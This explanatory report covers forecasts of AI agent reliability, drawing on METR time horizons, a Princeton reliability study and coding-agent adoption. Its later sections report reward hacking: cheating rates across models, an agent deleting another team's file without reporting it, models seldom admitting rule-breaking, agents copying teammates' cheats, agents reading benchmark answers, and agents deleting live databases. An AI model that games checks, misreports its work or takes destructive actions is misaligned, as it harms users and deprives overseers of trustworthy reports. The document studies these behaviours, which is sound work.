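METR published its first results in March 2025. They showed the horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it enlarged its test set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the models it could still run. These are some of the 50% horizons on the larger set:

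| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (measured by May 2026) | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

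The first four rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the Mythos figures come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

The estimated doubling time for task length depends on the period measured. METR gives 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 (interval 107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025. A forecaster who uses only recent data instead of the full record can therefore get a growth rate more than twice as high.

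The trend is more certain than the individual horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow.

### Why the latest readings are uncertain

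METR's test set has become too easy for the best models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Only five tasks take at least 16 hours, and since May 2026 METR has warned that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

There are so few long tasks that a handful can change the result. In a March analysis, METR (2026) left out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, and the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Almost all of the drop came from a few research-engineering tasks at which the model was unusually good. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, so the high scores were probably genuine, but a slightly different choice of tasks would have given a very different horizon.

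Each task also has full instructions and a result that software can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

METR addressed some of this in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker on tasks that required judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none of them useful.

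### From half the time to 99.9%

A business that wants an agent to issue refunds has little use for a 50% horizon. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. If design mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would score 98%.

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a way to estimate the missing figures. Ord's half-life model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. If T50 is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

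S(t) = 0.5^(t/T50)

A task twice as long as the 50% horizon has a 25% chance of success, and one half as long has a 71% chance. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p, which is T50 × ln(1/p) / ln 2. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the results are:

| Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 minute |
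| 99.99% | 6 seconds |

At high success rates, each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes the horizon about ten times shorter. For agents to reach the higher success rate on tasks of the original length, the 50% horizon has to grow tenfold, which takes about 3.3 doublings. That takes 23 months at a doubling time of 210 days, 15 months at 135 days, and about ten months at the 89 days that METR measured for the period since 2024.

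The same arithmetic gives dates. In February 2026 a model with a 12-hour horizon would have completed about 94% of hour-long tasks under this model. This is when it would reach higher rates on tasks of that length:

| Success on hour-long tasks | Doubling every 210 days | Every 135 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | mid-2027 | early 2027 | autumn 2026 |
| 99.9% | mid-2029 | spring 2028 | mid-2027 |
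| 99.999% | spring 2033 | autumn 2030 | early 2029 |

The half-life model supports Karpathy's claim that every nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the failure rate on a task of fixed length halves at the same rate, so each nine takes as long as the one before. The optimists and Karpathy disagree only about how long that is. He recalled Tesla gaining a nine every 20 to 30 months, and the long-run trend in METR's data gives 23 months. The model implies that agents will gain nines much faster than Tesla did only if the faster growth since 2024 lasts.

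### The measured 80% horizons are too short

The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours for Opus 4.6, but METR's curve gives about 1 hour 10 minutes, less than a third as long. The mismatch also appears beyond Opus 4.6. Todd reports that the best 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026. At about that time, METR put the best 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, from which the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of at least five hours.

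Some of the gap comes from METR's method. Models occasionally fail tasks that take a person only a few minutes. Fitting those failures makes the logistic curve too shallow, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. When METR tested this by counting every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 rose to just over two hours and its 50% horizon fell to nine hours. For a 50% horizon of nine hours, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, so part of the gap remains.

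METR also tried a Weibull curve, which statisticians use for survival times. It allows the chance of failure per minute to rise or fall as a task goes on. The half-life model is the special case in which that chance stays constant. With a correction for errors in task lengths, the Weibull fit gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 6 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 14 minutes. These horizons imply that doubling a task's length multiplies the agent's exposure to failure by only about 1.6.

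That sounds like good news for long tasks, but it is bad news for reliability, because shortening a task removes less of the risk. Extending each curve to higher success rates gives these results:

| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Months per nine, at 210 and 135 days | Hour-long tasks at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 23 and 15 | mid-2029 or spring 2028 |
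| Weibull, corrected for timing errors | 1.2 hours | 40 seconds | 35 and 22 | autumn 2032 or spring 2030 |
| METR's logistic | 1.2 hours | 20 seconds | 39 and 25 | autumn 2033 or late 2030 |

The 99% column is too speculative to take literally, because it extends curves fitted to a few hundred tasks far beyond what those tasks can show. The number of months needed for each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, is more useful. This number is constant within each of the three curves, but it is at least 50% higher in the two that METR fitted to its data. Using those curves moves the forecast date for 99.9% reliability on hour-long tasks from the late 2020s to the early 2030s.

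These calculations assume that a model's horizons at every success rate grow at the same rate. METR expects this because the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. The March analysis gives some further support, since a version that gave every model the same slope predicted unseen results better than any alternative. But this evidence only covers success rates up to 80%, and the assumption could fail above that in two ways.

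Some failures may have nothing to do with task length. METR tried a success curve that never rises above 99.5%, based loosely on research in which people fail trivial tasks once in 100 or 200 attempts. If agents have a ceiling like that, a longer horizon will never bring them to 99.9%, and developers will have to find and remove the cause of the remaining errors separately. Short tasks also may not be much easier than longer ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks for 26 AI systems and found that it hardly changed between two minutes and 30 minutes. Under the half-life model, agents should fail a two-minute task about a fifteenth as often as a 30-minute one. Cutting a job into short pieces may therefore improve reliability much less than that model predicts. Fithian's curve also means that going from 30 minutes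 to five hours was much harder than going from three minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

The half-life model probably fails because tasks differ in ways that length does not capture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The model's constant chance of failure per minute would have produced mixed results on nearly all of them. If a company assigns people the tasks that an agent always fails, the agent could be far more reliable on the rest than its average horizon suggests.

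### Horizons on real work

Two AI companies have begun to publish how well their agents do on their own staff's work, and the results are much lower than METR's. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

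*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such data from OpenAI and Google with 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's results. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios imply that the companies' own 80% horizons were only about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted.

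The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. METR had not measured these models, so Naam estimated their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Some real requests are also impossible to complete. If one in ten is, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. But these problems are unlikely to explain a 30-fold gap. On real work, as on METR's tasks, reliability falls off sooner than the half-life model predicts. Under that model, an agent that completes 46% of three-hour tasks should have an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes, several times OpenAI's figure.

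In another test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index. Forecasts based on METR's horizons are therefore most credible for well-defined work that software can check, and forecasts for other work should be later.

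### How the forecasts have done

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checks the numerical predictions in *AI 2027*, the best-known fast scenario, which Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write. It divides actual progress on each measure by predicted progress. Overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by July 2026 a preliminary update had raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence would move from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it a little later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow.

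Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecast, and one of the grades depends heavily on which version of the forecast is used. The 80% coding horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as their underlying model had predicted. But the graph they published, which readers saw in 2025, contained an error, and the horizon grew only 0.66 times as fast as the line on that graph.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, underestimated how fast the horizon would grow. In January 2026 she expected the best 50% horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6's horizon was measured at 12 hours, she called this forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's original tasks can't be used to check the second forecast because they stop being informative at 16 hours.

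According to Cotra's correction, METR's set had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them (74%) at least once but only four (21%) reliably. That gap is much wider than the one Wan and colleagues found on shorter business tasks.

Cotra also suggested that horizons may stop mattering beyond a few weeks of work, because people already divide month-long projects into parts. Agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might then be able to keep a project of any size going. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a project well is itself a long task. The idea also depends heavily on how consistently agents succeed. Under the half-life model, 99% success on 80-hour tasks requires a 50% horizon of about 5,500 hours, which agents would reach in mid-2029 if horizons doubled every 135 days.

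Todd scored forecasts by several groups, including a panel of experts and superforecasters that he joined in 2025. Most panellists expected an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, which models reached in April. Todd had predicted six hours and still seemed on course in October. He did much worse on mathematics. He expected models to score 32% on the hard FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. He attributes much of his caution to forecasting a rate midway between the long-run trend and the faster trend since 2024, while progress stayed on the faster one.

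Sorting the scored items by milestone shows how little they cover dependability:

| Forecast | Result | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 74.5% | Capability |
| Cotra, January: 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | At least 16 hours by May | Capability |
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September | Capability |
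| Most panellists: 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April | Partly dependability |
| *AI 2027*: growth of the 80% coding horizon | 0.66 or 1.04 times the predicted pace | Partly dependability |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI revenue of $18 billion a year | About $20 billion | Routine use |
| Most panellists: AI assists 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% | Routine use |

Of the measures here, the 80% horizon comes closest to measuring dependability, but it still allows one failure in five. Lifland and Kokotajlo's scenario accurately described the agents of 2025 as impressive in theory but "in practice unreliable", though it didn't give a failure rate or a date by which the problem would end. The forecasters' good record is therefore strong evidence that capability will keep growing quickly, but weak evidence about when agents will reach 99.9% reliability.

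### Whether AI will speed up its own improvement

The fastest forecasts assume that AI will do more and more of the research that improves it, so doubling times will keep shrinking. Until late 2026, the evidence for this was mostly companies' descriptions of their own work. METR then spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, interviewing staff and examining internal data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

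Outsiders can't check that last figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The assessment is still better evidence than a company's own estimate, because METR took no payment and was free to publish its main conclusions.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers would have to become about ten times as productive to double the overall pace of AI progress. Better models come from both more computing power and better methods, so if computing power grows as before, methods must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, labour must become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises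 this to about ten because the easy discoveries would run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12 times, which is close, but self-reports are poor evidence and each step of the calculation could be wrong by a lot.

Cotra notes that naively extrapolating compounding gains leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. If either is right about where this leads, the half-life calculations and everything based on them will soon be out of date.

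A small experiment gives more direct evidence of how much a better model helps. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The gain is substantial, but the task was ideal for AI because a program's speed is easy to measure.

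People still do the parts of research that are hard to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", defined as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. OpenAI's researchers still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Epoch AI likewise found that the measured acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can verify an answer.

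If horizons nevertheless now double twice as fast as in 2025, or about every 68 days, each additional nine of reliability would take about seven months under the half-life model and about a year on the curves that fit METR's data better. On any of these curves, agents could reach three nines (99.9%) on hour-long, well-specified tasks before the end of the decade.

Faster research would be less useful to a company that has to prove its agent works. Showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, and the count restarts with each new model. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that rate, a company would have to run about 40 cases a day to finish testing one model before the next was released.

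## Measurements of agent reliability across model generations

Forecasters who use METR's time horizons have to infer an agent's reliability from them. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measured reliability more directly by giving 15 models the same tasks repeatedly and under changed conditions. They concluded that two years of new models had brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. Their scores also allow a more hopeful reading, because the most accurate agents succeed every time on far more tasks than the least accurate ones. The newest models scored are from May 2026. Newer tests deal mainly with cheating, which is rare in some of the latest models and common in others.

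### Four concerns from older industries

Each of the study's four dimensions corresponds to an existing practice in an older industry:

- Consistency: aviation standards require flight-critical software to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same outputs.
- Robustness: a car-safety standard covers accidents in which every component works as designed but a sensor meets conditions it can't handle.
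- Predictability: nuclear engineers list the ways a reactor could fail and estimate the probability of each.
- Safety: aviation regulators set the lowest permitted failure rates for the failures that would do the most harm.

Reliability engineers normally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think nobody can yet apply that definition to agents. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it isn't always clear what counts as a failure, and nobody can list all the requests and websites an agent will encounter. The researchers offer their metrics as a working substitute, and point out that software reliability engineering also began by counting defects, before it had a theory.

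### How the study scores an agent

Every score ranges from 0 to 1. Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent solved a given task. An agent that solves a task in four runs out of five has p = 0.8 and scores 0.6², or 0.36, on that task. An agent that solves it in three runs out of five scores 0.04. An agent scores 1 if it solves the task in all five runs or in none of them, because always failing is also consistent.

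These are the formulas for each dimension:

| Dimension | Score |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Average of three parts: same outcome, similar actions, similar cost |
| Robustness | Average of three ratios: success rate under changed conditions ÷ normal success rate, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
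| Safety | 1 − (share of tasks with a rule violation × average severity of the violations) |
| Overall reliability | Average of consistency, robustness and predictability |

The overall score excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% could still have a high average.

The predictability formula, the Brier score, combines two abilities that the study also reports separately. Calibration is whether an agent that says it is 70% confident is right 70% of the time. Discrimination is whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, and a discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always says "70%" is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which cases to check.

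### The tests

Rabanser and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). GAIA's 165 questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and each has one short correct answer. People typically get more than 90% of them right. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer, changes bookings or issues refunds under the company's rules, and passes if the database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

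Each agent did every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers minimized the randomness of its output. They then changed the conditions by having GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrite the instructions the way people really type, with typos and abbreviations. They also altered date formats and data field names, and injected faults such as time-outs into 20% of the agents' tool calls. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record for broken rules.

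### What the scores show

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, reports the final scores averaged over the two sets of tasks. Accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

| Measure | All 15 agents | The three most accurate agents (79–80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome each time | 0.55–0.87 | 0.81–0.87 |
| Same kinds of action | 0.77–0.90 | 0.79–0.90 |
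| Same order of actions | 0.58–0.78 | 0.63–0.78 |
| Similar cost | 0.68–0.81 | 0.74–0.81 |
| Calibration | 0.36–0.93 | 0.80–0.85 |
| Discrimination | 0.54–0.75 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Tool faults | 0.81–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |
| Changed data formats | 0.82–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.76–0.96 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Tasks without a rule violation | 0.67–0.99 | 0.94–0.99 |

Rabanser and colleagues compared models by release date and found moderate gains in reliability on τ-bench over 24 months and almost none on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench's fixed tools make consistent behaviour easier, whereas agents on GAIA work on the open web.

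Calibration improved noticeably. Early models were often confident about tasks they failed, while recent ones, especially Claude models, give confidence estimates closer to their true success rates. Even so, every model was overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stalled or got worse on GAIA. The most accurate agent scored only 0.54 for discrimination, so a company that sent the agent's least confident cases to a reviewer would catch only slightly more errors than if it picked cases at random. Discrimination this weak removes most of the benefit that Chatrath and colleagues found in reviewing selected cases.

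Newer models also broke far fewer rules. Nearly all the violations happened on τ-bench, where the averages imply that the least accurate agent broke a rule on about 65% of its tasks, compared with about 2% to 11% for the three most accurate agents. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Reworded instructions reduced agents' success more than faulty tools did. A score of 0.85 means that an agent lost 15% of its successes when its instructions were reworded. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models' runs vary more because these models have more ways of solving a problem.

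### A flat consistency score can hide progress

The consistency score counts reliable failure the same as reliable success. Princeton University's *Benchmark*, a companion page with scores for GAIA only, lists two agents that both score 0.84 for outcome consistency, although one has 13% accuracy and the other 79%.

With five runs per task, a consistency score of 0.84 means the agent got the same result every time on roughly 75% to 83% of the tasks. The more accurate agent must therefore have solved at least 58% of the tasks in all five runs, while the less accurate one did so on at most 13%. A company would regard this difference as a large gain in dependability, but the two agents' consistency scores are identical.

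The scores also suggest that failures are concentrated in particular tasks. An agent with the same 80% chance of solving every task would score about 0.49 on average. The three agents with accuracy near 80% scored between 0.81 and 0.87, so they mostly failed the same tasks each time, as METR also found with GPT-5. A company has to find those tasks by testing, because the agent's confidence is a poor guide.

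Agents are still quite inconsistent. Even the best ones answered about a fifth of the GAIA questions correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others.

### How far to trust the measurements

With only 26 airline tasks, each is worth nearly four percentage points, and an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The moderate progress on τ-bench is therefore uncertain. Neither task set covers more than a small part of what companies want agents to do.

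The fault test was much milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. According to the code outline that Rabanser and colleagues published, the test software itself makes up to three attempts to recover from each fault, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail only 10.5% of the time, so agents would have met a fault in about 2% of their calls. The near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence of how agents would cope with a database that often goes down.

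Some of the reworded instructions were also easier than the originals. In one example, the original question is about the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, and a reworded version names Paris. Rewordings like this would make agents look more robust than they are.

Each set of tasks used only one scaffold, and a different one might have changed the results. Princeton University's *HAL*, the same group's accuracy leaderboard, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on another benchmark, CORE-Bench, with a scaffold that used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. After also correcting some grading errors, the group declared CORE-Bench solved. The reliability scores therefore apply to particular combinations of model and scaffold, and companies may already have better combinations.

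The equal weights are debatable too. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score, but 12 of the 15 agents score above 0.9 on it, so it mostly makes their overall scores more alike. Leaving it out would widen the gap between the best and worst agents from 0.18 to about 0.25. The score also rewards agents for doing things in the same order every time. An auditor may care about that, but many customers would not, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that users may want to drop this measure for creative work.

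An error in the preprint's formula made agents look less consistent than they were. The formula divided one estimate of the variation between runs by another that was calculated differently, subtracted the result from 1, and counted negative values as zero. For a task solved in four runs out of five, the division gave 0.20 ÷ 0.16 = 1.25, so the task scored zero. Every other task with mixed results also scored zero, whether the agent had succeeded four times or only twice. Four readers pointed out the mistake, and the published version uses the correct formula.

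The researchers also found that agents could access GAIA's answers. One file the agents could open contained the answers, and some folder names revealed which benchmark they were taking. Agents often went straight to a website that hosted a copy of the questions and answers. The researchers fixed all three problems for the final version. According to Princeton University, the general trend held after they made these corrections and added newer models.

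Rabanser and colleagues argue that applying their metrics before release could have revealed the weaknesses behind several real failures, including when Replit's agent deleted a database. That is plausible, but they matched the metrics to the failures afterwards and did not test the products.

### Whether better models make reliability redundant

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail, unless both are perfect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that making agents more capable ensures reliability only at the limit of perfect accuracy, where an agent is automatically consistent and can truthfully claim complete confidence every time. Today's agents are far from that limit, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

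The study's data support the objection more than this reply suggests. Across the 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is 0.92, and on GAIA alone it is 0.76. Part of this correlation results from how the scores are calculated. An agent that reports its average success rate as its confidence on every task gets a predictability score of 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%, though it is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail.

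Accuracy barely predicts how well an agent copes with reworded instructions (the correlation is 0.12). A company that chose its agent by accuracy alone could easily pick one that fails when customers phrase requests differently. More capable models will probably be more reliable on average, but a buyer still has to test for the particular kind of reliability it needs.

The point about harder benchmarks also matters less to a company than to a researcher. An airline's refund rules don't get much harder each year, so an agent's accuracy on that one job could approach 100% even while the best models keep failing new tests. The study has no data on agents that accurate, because its best ones fail about one task in five, and consistency could behave quite differently between 99% and 99.9%.

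### Models released since the study

The last models the Princeton group added to its tracker continued the earlier pattern. The group reports that they were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The tracker has no scores for GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so it can't show whether consistency or discrimination has improved since May.

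Newer evidence covers cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent cheats when it satisfies the check on its work without doing what the user wanted, or breaks a rule to complete the task. The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It publishes the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, across 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. The rates for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

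| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The agent would have passed a test that only measured free space.

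On this measure, GPT-6.2 Astra has about two nines, since it avoided cheating in 99.2% of runs. But newer models don't necessarily cheat less. Gray Swan's reports on GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Hydrogen are dated five days apart, and Hydrogen cheated 23 times as often. A developer's training methods apparently matter much more than a model's release date.

Earlier British tests support that explanation. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from the institute's cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, and these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1%. According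 to CyberScoop, the institute found no link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and its researchers suspected that training methods were the cause. When a user challenged the models about breaking the rules, the models admitted it was wrong in fewer than half of their replies.

OpenAI's measured rate went from 12.6% to about 1% within months, but the two tests are too different to show that its models became less likely to cheat. In the British test, models searched a computer system for hidden text and were forbidden to go outside set limits, which gave them a strong temptation and many ways to cheat. Gray Swan's test used more ordinary work. Deciding what counts as cheating is also difficult, and human and AI judges both make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this problem by planting loopholes in coding tasks so that software can automatically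 detect when an agent uses one.

The newest models from at least some developers therefore continue the improvement in rule-following that Rabanser and colleagues found. Their results don't yet overturn the finding that consistency and discrimination lag behind accuracy, because tests for cheating don't measure consistency or discrimination. An agent that never cheats could still give two customers different answers to the same question.

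Agents with low cheating rates may also cheat more when they work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and the rate reached 94% when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. On a new problem, 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. A company that runs agents in teams would have to test the whole team and remove rejected cheats from the records its agents share.

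## Coding agents, the most mature use

In March 2024 the best-known coding agent could fix about one in seven of the bugs in a standard test. By September 2026 Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 90% of the code added to the company's own software. Coding agents came into live use this quickly partly because the models improved, and partly because programmers already had tests, code review and ways to undo a bad change. Much of the agents' reliability still comes from these practices. Failures have increased in many companies where the practices did not keep up with the amount of new code, and agents that could reach live data without these safeguards have deleted it.

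### From demonstrations to most of the code

The startup Cognition presented Devin in March 2024 as the first AI software engineer. Devin resolved 13.86% of a sample of real bug reports from the SWE-bench test, compared with about 2% for earlier models working without help. The research company Answer.AI then gave Devin 20 tasks of its own and reported in January 2025 that Devin had completed three.

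Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, the next month. By that summer the best models fixed about 75% of the bugs in a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. Karpathy says coding agents began to "basically work" in December. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with agent activity on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, more than doubled between late 2025 and spring 2026.

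Adoption figures need careful reading because they count different things. Google's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) uses a survey of developers by DORA, its research programme on how teams deliver software. *AI in engineering* (2026) draws on customers of its publisher, DX, which measures programmers' work. The other figures describe only Anthropic. They come from *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026), *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026), and Anthropic's stock-market filing, which the Chinese financial site 金融界 covered in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

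| Period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | 95% | Survey respondents who rely on AI of any kind (other accounts of the survey give 90%) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Over 50% | Code merged by DX's customers that AI wrote |
| June 2026 | Over 80% | New production code merged at Anthropic that Claude wrote |
| August 2026 | 26% | Anthropic's research and development that Claude "leads" |
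| September 2026 | Over 90% | Contributions to Anthropic's code that Claude wrote |

Merging code means accepting it into the main version of a program. None of these figures measures how much code went live without a person checking it. Huamani explains that Claude "leads" a task when it can do most of it from a general instruction, still under human supervision. So Claude wrote nearly all of Anthropic's code, but people directed most of the research and development in more detail than a general instruction.

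According to the same filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This measures the volume of code, which may not reflect its usefulness, but the increase has changed code review. An engineer who spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need more than 22 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same pace, so either AI now does most of the reading or people read much less carefully.

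In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of all code within three to six months, according to a September 2025 article in The Information. The forecast was right about the direction but much too early, even for Anthropic, which seems to have passed 90% about a year after that period ended. Among DX's customers, the share was only a little over half.

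### Why programming came first

Programmers developed safeguards against their own mistakes decades before language models, and the same safeguards apply to coding agents. Tests compare a program's behaviour with what it should do, and can show within minutes whether a change broke something. An agent can run them and try again until they pass. Version control keeps every earlier state of the code, so anyone can restore one. A colleague reads each change before it is merged, and many companies release it to a small share of users first.

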